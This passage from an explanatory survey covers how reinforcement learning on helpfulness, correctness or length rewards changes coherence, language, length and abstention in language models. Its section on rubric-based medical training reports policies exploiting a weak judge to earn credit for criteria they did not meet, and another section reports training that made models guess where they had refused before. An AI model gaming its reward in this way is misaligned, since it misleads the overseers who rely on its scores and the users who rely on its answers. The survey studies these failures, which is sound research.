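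DeepSeek also found that performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell in one run as the reward for helpfulness rose. Codeforces measures problem-solving ability rather than readability. The reward came from a model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. In response to the decline, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In the same stage, it lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures led to incoherent text. A lower temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer. Some incoherence can therefore come from the way a model generates its answers, as with the repetitive UltraFeedback models described earlier.

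### How a reward for correctness can change the language

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model mixed languages more as GRPO training went on. Among answers to the same problem, those that mixed languages scored higher on average than those in one language, so GRPO made mixing more likely.

Suppose a model answers a Ukrainian mathematics problem eight times. It reasons in Ukrainian six times and gets three right, and it reasons in English twice and gets both right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong answer −1.29. The average advantage is then 0.77 for the English answers and −0.26 for the Ukrainian ones, so training favours English even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

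*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports experiments that used GRPO to train three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, translated into five languages. The table gives results on the GSM8K test problems for seven of the fifteen combinations of model and language.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target-language words before | Target-language words after |
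|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Korean | 6.6% | 46.5% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 56.0% | 62.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

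Accuracy rose in every case, but the effect on which language the model reasoned in varied widely. Llama almost completely stopped reasoning in Ukrainian. In Thai, it gained nearly as much accuracy and still did most of its reasoning in Thai, so a large gain doesn't always require a change of language.

How much English a model used before training may explain part of the difference. In four of the fifteen combinations, English made up less than 3% of the starting model's words, and none of these models switched. In the other eleven, the starting share was above 5%, and seven switched. This fits with GRPO, which can only reinforce English reasoning that the model already samples.

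Harder problems can still trigger a switch to English in a model that uses little of it. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen used Korean for 94.0% of its words. When harder problems were mixed in, that share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on MATH500, a more difficult test, was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. Some of that difference may come from practice on harder problems rather than from the use of English.

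### How much accuracy depends on the switch

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes a persistent trade-off between accuracy and staying in the target language. To test it, the researchers tried to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. In each of three runs, they either lowered the temperature used to generate training answers, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability, or trained on four languages at once.

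| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K words in Ukrainian | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 words in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
| Most likely tokens only | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
| Four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

On GSM8K, all three remedies kept about 80% of the words in Ukrainian and still raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points, so most of the 17-point gain didn't depend on switching to English. On MATH500, almost none of the gain remained, and the model trained on four languages did worse than the untrained one.

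The trade-off therefore looks much stronger for hard problems, at least in a model of this size. But restricting the sampling also makes a model try fewer solutions, which can lower accuracy in any language. A language-consistency reward, which doesn't restrict sampling, also kept the model reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy again improved less than with ordinary GRPO.

### Does mixing languages help?

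If a model reasons better in English, forcing it to use another language may lower its accuracy. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* by controlling which scripts three models could use in their reasoning. They gave the models logic puzzles in six languages and blocked tokens from all but the permitted scripts until the final answer.

For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when models had to reason in the puzzle's own script, and substantially higher with Latin or Chinese script. For Hindi puzzles, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by at least 44% in relative terms and more than doubled it in one model. Wang, Lange and colleagues therefore suggest that language mixing may be a useful adaptation that training should not simply eliminate.

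However, the results are better evidence for reasoning in a language the model knows well than for mixing languages. Allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting the reasoning to the puzzle's own script gave about the same accuracy as no restriction. These comparisons don't rule out a benefit from mixing French and English, which share a script. The paper also cites a contrary result from Xie and colleagues (2025), who found that answers to logic puzzles were more accurate without language mixing.

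Language mixing occurred mainly in the reasoning, while final answers usually stayed in the language of the question. Someone who reads only the answer may notice no loss of readability, but the mixing could make the reasoning unreadable to a person who wants to check it.

Language mixing can result from imitation as well as from reinforcement learning. Llama-3.3-70B's average mixing score rose from 0.07 to 0.23 after it learned to imitate R1's outputs. This score measures how evenly the lines of reasoning are spread across languages. It is zero when all the reasoning is in one language, so it would not detect a complete switch from Ukrainian to English.

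### Grammar and organisation at different KL strengths

Text can become incoherent even when it stays in one language. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored grammar and narrative separately while varying the strength of the KL penalty.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B were trained to continue the words "Once upon a time", with the length of the text in characters as the reward. Each policy went through 15 steps of GRPO, with 400 stories per step. GPT-5-mini then gave 400 stories from each policy a narrative score and a grammar score, both on a scale of 0 to 10. The narrative score covered the order of events, the consistency of characters and settings, and whether the story reached a conclusion. The grammar score ignored the plot.

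In both models, the policies that wrote the longest stories had lower scores for narrative and grammar. One set of Llama runs varied the penalty strength β from 0 to 1.95. The six policies with β at or below 0.0042 scored lowest on both measures. Their scores didn't follow the order of β, so penalties this weak seem to have made little difference. From 0.0195 upwards, policies with stronger penalties scored higher. The policies at 0.42 and 1.95 scored at least as well as the untrained model, but wrote much shorter stories than the weakly penalised policies.

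For Qwen, the larger model, the narrative score rose with length at first and then fell, so length conflicted with narrative coherence only once the stories were already fairly long. A very short story may lack a middle or an ending, and some extra length can make it more complete.

The length limit could explain some of the later decline, since stories that reached 2,048 tokens were cut off and might lack a conclusion. A missing conclusion would lower a story's narrative score but should hardly affect its grammar score, so the lower grammar scores suggest that the writing itself got worse. A second judge, GPT-5-nano, found the same pattern, but both judges are OpenAI models and may share biases.

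The experiment shows that training can damage coherence when the reward doesn't measure it, and that a KL penalty can limit the damage. Counting characters is a much cruder reward than rating helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that a helpfulness reward would have the same effect.

### A policy more fluent than its judge

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* that fluency can survive reinforcement learning even when the judge writes poorly. They started from NorMistral 11B, a model trained extensively on Norwegian text, and briefly trained it to follow instructions using 1,000 English examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with a policy gradient and a KL penalty. Mistral Nemo 12B judged the model's Norwegian answers on overall quality, including correctness, safety and conciseness, but was not instructed to reward fluency.

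Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the trained policy had a win rate of 91.8% against Mistral Nemo and 67.5% against a model trained to imitate machine-translated answers. The difference from the imitation-trained model was often small, and the raters considered about a third of those pairs equally fluent.

The result didn't depend on one judge. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was 0.067. In a longer run, fluency rose in the first 50 steps, mainly because the model stopped answering in English, and then stayed at about 93.

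The automatic scorer is a version of NorMistral, so it might be biased towards the policy's phrasing. But it agreed with the native speakers in 85.5% of the cases where they had a clear preference, and the speakers' own comparisons support the main result.

### Why a model's own samples can preserve fluency

Samuel and colleagues suggest that fluency remained stable because the policy learned only from its own answers, which were already fluent. The difference is clearest for a single choice of token. Before choosing, a model gives each possible token k a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities π_k. If a training text contains token k, imitation changes its logit in proportion to

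$$1-\pi_k.$$

With a policy gradient, the average change is instead proportional to

$$\pi_k\,(r_k-\bar r),$$

where r_k is the average reward of answers that continue with token k and r̄ is the average over all the policy's choices.

Suppose the policy chooses a natural Norwegian word 99% of the time and an awkward translation from English 1% of the time. If a training text contains the awkward word, imitation pushes its logit up by 0.99. If both words earn the same reward, a policy gradient doesn't push the logit up or down on average. Even if the judge scores the awkward word 0.1 higher, the average push is only about 0.001. A judge that can't distinguish natural from awkward Norwegian therefore does little harm, provided it doesn't consistently score the awkward version higher.

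If awkward wording earns more reward than fluent wording, each training update makes it slightly more common, which makes later updates larger. This is how English could take over Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, even though Llama learned only from its own samples, as did R1-Zero and the story-writing models. Learning from its own samples therefore protects a model's fluency only if disfluent text doesn't earn more reward.

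The Norwegian experiments support this explanation but don't isolate it, because the imitation-trained model learned from translated text and so differed from the reinforcement-learned policy in both example quality and training method. A comparison with a model that imitated its own best answers would separate the two. Earlier exposure to poor text also lowered fluency. Fluency after reinforcement learning was 94.2 when the researchers left the 1,000 initial examples in English and 91.0 when they translated them into Norwegian.

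### When coherence fell and when it held

The cases differ most clearly in whether less coherent text earned more reward. Reasoning in English solved more of the Ukrainian problems, and long stories earned more than short ones even when they were less coherent. Neither reward offset this advantage. In the Reddit and Norwegian experiments, the scores reflected the overall quality of an answer, so incoherent text had no comparable advantage. This fits the covariance rule from the background section, under which a quality falls if higher-reward answers tend to be worse in that respect.

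The amount of optimisation also mattered. The Reddit summaries became worse when the KL penalty was too weak, and coherence in the story experiment was higher when the penalty was stronger. However, values of the penalty coefficient β cannot be compared between studies, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward. DeepSeek's 0.001 and Harris and colleagues' 0.0042 may therefore restrain the model to very different degrees.

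The strongest evidence comes from comparisons within a study, such as DeepSeek's runs with and without the language reward. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence because the models, tasks and measures all differ. A share of Ukrainian words, a judge's score for a story and a native speaker's preference measure different qualities. The Reddit ratings cover short summaries, while the language results mostly concern reasoning that a user may never read.

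None of these experiments shows that a gain in helpfulness caused a loss of coherence. The closest test is from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models with a reward for overall preference and had coherence rated separately. Their models scored higher than the supervised models on both overall quality and coherence. DeepSeek did use a reward model for helpfulness, but the decline it reported was in programming.

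## What happens to correctness, brevity and abstention when helpfulness is rewarded

Rewards for helpfulness tend to favour answers that cover more of what a user might want to know. But longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong and more material the user didn't ask for. If a guess can earn a reward and "I don't know" cannot, training also makes guessing more common. The overall score can therefore rise while the model writes longer answers, makes more errors and abstains less often.

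### Relevance against completeness

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment that gave several parts of helpfulness their own rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, they trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked the errors in its answers, and these marks were used to train three reward models. The relevance model was trained to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, and the factuality model to detect sentences that the passages didn't support. The completeness model scored the whole answer. PPO then maximised a weighted sum of the three rewards, with a KL penalty.

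Wu and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and varied the weight on relevance. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of text that the reward models classified as error-free, while completeness is a raw score with no fixed range.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
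| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

More weight on relevance made the answers shorter, less complete and less factual. Factuality and completeness rose and fell together because the model could improve both by copying from the passages, which also added background that the question didn't ask for.

The conflict also changed during training. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Stopping at step 250 would have changed which quality appeared to be getting worse.

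Removing one reward at a time had larger effects:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

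The model copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance reward, and answered directly but invented more when trained without the factuality reward. Training with all three rewards improved factuality and completeness over the supervised model without reducing relevance, so the supervised model was not on the Pareto frontier.

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy on a single reward for overall human preference. It became more factual than the supervised model, but its relevance score on the test questions fell from 0.513 to 0.482. The policy trained on three rewards kept the score at 0.513 and did better on both other dimensions, so the loss was avoidable. This comparison is biased toward the three-reward policy because it was trained on these scores, but human annotators also found fewer errors of both kinds in its answers.

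Part of the conflict between relevance and completeness may come from the relevance model. It classified only 70% of sentence parts correctly, and all 20 mistakes the researchers inspected concerned background information. People can reasonably disagree about how much background an answer needs.

### Medical answers that satisfied the rubric

Rubrics divide helpfulness into many small criteria, but they can still favour completeness over everything else. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separately examined whether the judge that supplies the reward credits criteria an answer doesn't meet and whether the rubric leaves out qualities that matter.

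One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was used only for evaluation. On the model's answers before GRPO training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

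With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. To see what the policy was learning, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They calculated the weighted share that the whole panel rejected:

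$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion, and J is 1 if all three panel members mark it as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed a similar rise, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

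With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Some of these rejections may be the panel's mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did.

HealthBench provided an outside check on the medical runs. With the weaker judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

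The judge wrongly credited criteria in three ways, about equally often. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something that wasn't in the answer. In the rest, it accepted a related point instead of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers from the policy, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric:

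$$\Delta=\text{average per token of }\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it could see it. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Δ is therefore useful for deciding when to stop training against a weak judge. But because the comparison uses answers written to fit the rubric, Δ is unlikely to reveal a quality the rubric leaves out.

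### A better judge with the same rubric

Even after training with the stronger judge, the panel usually preferred the untrained model's answers when it could not see the rubric. Across 500 medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% without it.

The panel also scored both sets of answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

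| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel members scored the trained model higher on completeness and lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points with the stronger judge, compared with 1.65 with the weaker one. Judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model there, choosing the trained one in only 37.6% of comparisons.

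The proposed explanation is that the criteria mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%.

Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of correctness and avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise in inclusion criteria added about 13.4 points to the total and the fall in correctness and avoidance subtracted only 0.2, so the fall had almost no effect on the reward.

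The loss of factual correctness needs careful interpretation because the average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01).

The panel scores answers by their number of errors, giving 5 to an answer with one or two minor errors and 3 to one with three or four. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three, so the longer answer scores lower even though the model is just as reliable per claim. Much of the measured loss of correctness could therefore come from length. The extra errors would still matter to a patient, who may act on any of them.

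The panel also had instructions to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it probably widened the gap between the verdicts with and without the rubric.

On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model gained 0.84 points for completeness and lost 0.42 for correctness, 1.38 for conciseness and 0.24 overall. These losses were smaller more likely because the answers were shorter, at 3,444 characters on average, than because HealthBench's own rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors. Those rubrics can't explain the difference, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and the panel saw none when it gave these scores.

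Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. They did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration with only one random seed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a causal test, because it changed only the way the medical criteria were combined, and this recovered part of the lost appropriateness.

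### When every training problem has an answer

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to abstain when it can't answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied this with a reward for correct answers rather than for general helpfulness. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

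Training made all four models less likely to refuse to answer unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They made these by having o3-mini alter solvable problems, for instance by deleting a number that the solution needs. On an altered problem, only a refusal earned the reward. The table compares models trained with and without these problems:

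| Model | Unanswerable problems refused, without → with | GSM8K accuracy, without → with | AMC 2023 accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The reward explains why ordinary training removed the refusals. A refusal and a wrong answer both earned 0, so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected reward. Now suppose that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that the model would solve it with probability p if it had an answer. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p. Refusing is therefore better when

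$$u>\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

In ordinary training, every problem has an answer, so refusing is never better than answering. When training includes unanswerable problems, a model that solves half of the answerable ones should refuse if it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that the problem has no answer.

The loss of refusals seems avoidable. They disappeared because the training set never rewarded them, and a small change to that set brought most of them back in the three larger models. Accuracy on MATH-500 did not change in either of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so learning mathematics didn't require them to stop refusing. The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems in its training set. When these made up 30% of the set, it refused about 90% of the time, and its average accuracy on answerable problems changed little.

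Some conflict remained, especially on AMC 2023, where accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. One possible reason is that models learn to give up on hard problems that they could sometimes solve. By the formula, if a model would solve a problem only 10% of the time, refusing is the better choice once the chance that the problem has no answer exceeds 9%. However, AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and accuracy fell less on Olympiad problems, which are harder.

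The altered problems may also have contributed. In a manual check, only 87% of o3-mini's changes made the problem unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing to answer a solvable one. Accuracy fell more with larger shares of unanswerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

The refusals also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of them after the mixed training, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so the model may have learned to recognise questions without answers or to refuse more factual questions whether or not they have answers.

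### PPO compared with other preference methods

The training method can also affect how qualities change. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the same supervised LLaMA-7B model in several ways on a mixture of general and safety-related preferences. Besides PPO and DPO, they used KTO, which learns from separate answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training. They also tried best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model as PPO.

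LLaMA-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity applied only to harmful requests and measured whether a refusal also explained the danger or offered safe guidance. Diversity measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed. These results come from prompts similar to the training data, with a sampling temperature of 1:

| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
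|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 74.0% | 86.0% | 61.2% | 53.9% | 0.469 |
| PPO | 77.6% | 95.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 0.480 |
| DPO | 76.5% | 96.6% | 43.1% | 94.0% | 0.474 |
| KTO | 79.7% | 98.0% | 40.1% | 86.3% | 0.459 |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 93.4% | 61.9% | 72.8% | 0.485 |
| Best of 16 | 75.6% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 75.0% | 0.469 |

Every method improved safety and proactivity without lowering factuality. The clearest loss was in conciseness under DPO and KTO, which also had the highest proactivity. Longer refusals have more room for advice, but the same tendency toward length makes answers to ordinary questions wordy. Average diversity hardly changed, although one of its three components, based on similarity of meaning, fell under every training method except ORPO.

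The methods differed more on unfamiliar prompts. On one new set of harmful requests, DPO scored 92% for safety, PPO 86%, KTO 80% and ORPO 71%. On a new set of ordinary instructions, DPO scored 66% for factuality and KTO 67%, but PPO scored 59%, slightly below the supervised model's 61%.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balanced conciseness with proactivity, but this is uncertain because their figures conflict. At a temperature of 0.1, one set of results gives PPO a conciseness score of 64%, while the error rates listed for the same test imply 31%, which would make PPO the least concise method.

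The best-of-16 result gives some reason to doubt the higher conciseness figure. When PPO's reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the supervised model, conciseness fell from 61% to 51%. By the covariance rule, a policy trained on that reward should also become less concise, at least at first. People also agreed with the judge on only 63% of conciseness verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether PPO avoids the wordiness seen with DPO.

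The researchers kept the PPO run's KL divergence below 6 because refusals of harmless requests rose steeply beyond that point. Strong optimisation produced too many refusals because the reward covered safety as well as general instructions. Mathematics training, which rewarded only correct answers, had produced too few.

### Choosing the prompts for the last stage

Larger training projects have to protect many earlier skills at once. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Mathematics and coding came early because programs could check the answers. Training against a learned reward model came last because the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek used preference rewards only near the end of R1's training, as described earlier, for similar reasons.

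The last stage was meant to make final answers more helpful, harmless and concise. The team tried several sources of prompts and found that some damaged other skills:

- Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, noticeably lowered coding and instruction-following.
- On prompts from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.
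- Prompts for instruction-following and tool use proved unsuitable because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met complex requirements.

The team used HH-RLHF and removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, which left 75,815 of 112,052. They trained with GRPO and a length penalty that lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only when the reward model's score was positive.

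The final model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The instruction-following score rose from 80.0% to 80.7%, and the mathematics scores changed by at most 1.3 points. Open-ended answers therefore improved without the earlier loss of instruction-following, which suggests that the loss came from the prompts and how well the reward model could score them.

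Chang and colleagues describe the failed runs without giving their scores, so the size of the losses is unclear. They also report no coding results from immediately before and after the successful stage. They introduced the length penalty because answers had been growing longer without becoming more useful, but they report no run without it, so its effect on other skills remains untested.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

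Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning caused smaller losses in existing skills than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

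Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-skill and old-skill performance under GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. As the new skill improved, the old skills stayed almost unchanged with GRPO but declined substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss in old skills.

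GRPO may have preserved old skills better than supervised fine-tuning either because the model learned from its own answers or because it used wrong answers as negative examples. To separate these explanations, the researchers tested a policy gradient method that learned only from the model's own correct answers, and an offline method that learned from fixed examples of both right and wrong answers. The policy gradient method preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while the offline method resembled supervised fine-tuning, so learning from the model's own answers mattered more than using negative examples.

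The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over the starting model's answers, whereas the penalty described in the background section is averaged over the trained policy's answers.

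The image experiment also showed that supervised training does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. A label counted as correct if it had the same parity as the digit shown, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 2 or 8. Many labellings were therefore fully correct, and supervised training on the one closest to the network's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

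For a reward of 1 or 0, they proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution over answers, that policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/p & \text{if } y \text{ succeeds}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where p is the starting model's chance of success. Successful answers keep their relative frequencies, as A and C did in the sourdough example when the reward counted only helpfulness.

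The same formula shows why this kind of training can still remove refusals. If "I don't know" always earns 0, its probability goes to zero even in the policy closest to the starting model. Small overall drift preserves qualities that the reward does not score, but not behaviour that is scored as failure.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded success on tasks with checkable answers. The Rufus-Air regressions show that a learned reward can harm instruction-following and coding even when the policy learns from its own answers. But the imitation-trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had lower multiple-choice scores, which is consistent with supervised training causing more forgetting. Most of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* test knowledge or problem-solving, and none uses a judge to check whether ordinary answers have become wordy. A model could keep its scores on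 them and still write answers nearly three times as long, as the medical model did.

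## Checking whether a model judge measures the dimension it names

Model judges or reward models measured most of the gains and losses described so far. If a judge's coherence score falls after training, the answers may have become harder to follow, or the judge may have reacted to factual errors or extra length. A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer the same score each time. It is valid for coherence if its coherence score rises and falls with coherence, and not with other qualities.

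### Reliable scores that are still wrong

A judge that gives every answer a 4 is perfectly reliable but measures nothing, and real judges can have a milder form of this problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies, three times each. Nine reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring, and the other three needed the average of two scorings. However, the judges' total scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, and the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient judge's on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Averaging repeated scores reduces random noise but not the errors a judge makes every time.

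A judge's harshness matters less when the same judge scores a model before and after training, because a constant offset cancels out. The offset no longer cancels if the judge changes in between. Average scores were 133 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a researcher who scored the reference model with the older version and the trained model with the newer one could report a large decline that never happened.

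Some reliability statistics say little about the judge at all. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded them. Zhu calculated KR-20, a coefficient that shows how consistently the items rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. With K items whose verdicts have an average correlation of ρ, the coefficient is approximately

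$$\frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

For ten items and a correlation of 0.098, the coefficient is 0.52 even if the judge makes no mistakes. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative. The judge marked as present 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked, but marked as missing only 0.1% of those it contained. Many answers had a sentence on a related point in place of the missing item, so a policy trained on these verdicts could sometimes earn credit for an item it had not included.

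### Editing one dimension at a time

A researcher can test a model judge directly by changing one dimension of an answer, keeping the others fixed and checking which scores change. To test coherence, the researcher can shuffle the answer's paragraphs. If an answer explains how sourdough rises and then uses that explanation to give three reasons why a loaf might collapse, shuffling can put the reasons before the explanation they depend on. The coherence score should then fall, but the verbosity and complexity scores should stay the same because the words, facts and length haven't changed.

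Shuffling an answer's paragraphs doesn't always change only its coherence. If the paragraphs are baking steps, a new order makes the instructions wrong, so the correctness score should fall too. If they are unrelated tips, the new order may read just as well. People should check that each shuffled answer is harder to follow but no less accurate. Helpfulness is a poor control because a jumbled answer is also less helpful.

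The test also needs edits that leave coherence alone. Changing the oven temperature from 230 °C to 130 °C makes the answer wrong but no less clear, and replacing a few words with synonyms should affect neither score. The table shows invented results for two judges that score from 0 to 4:

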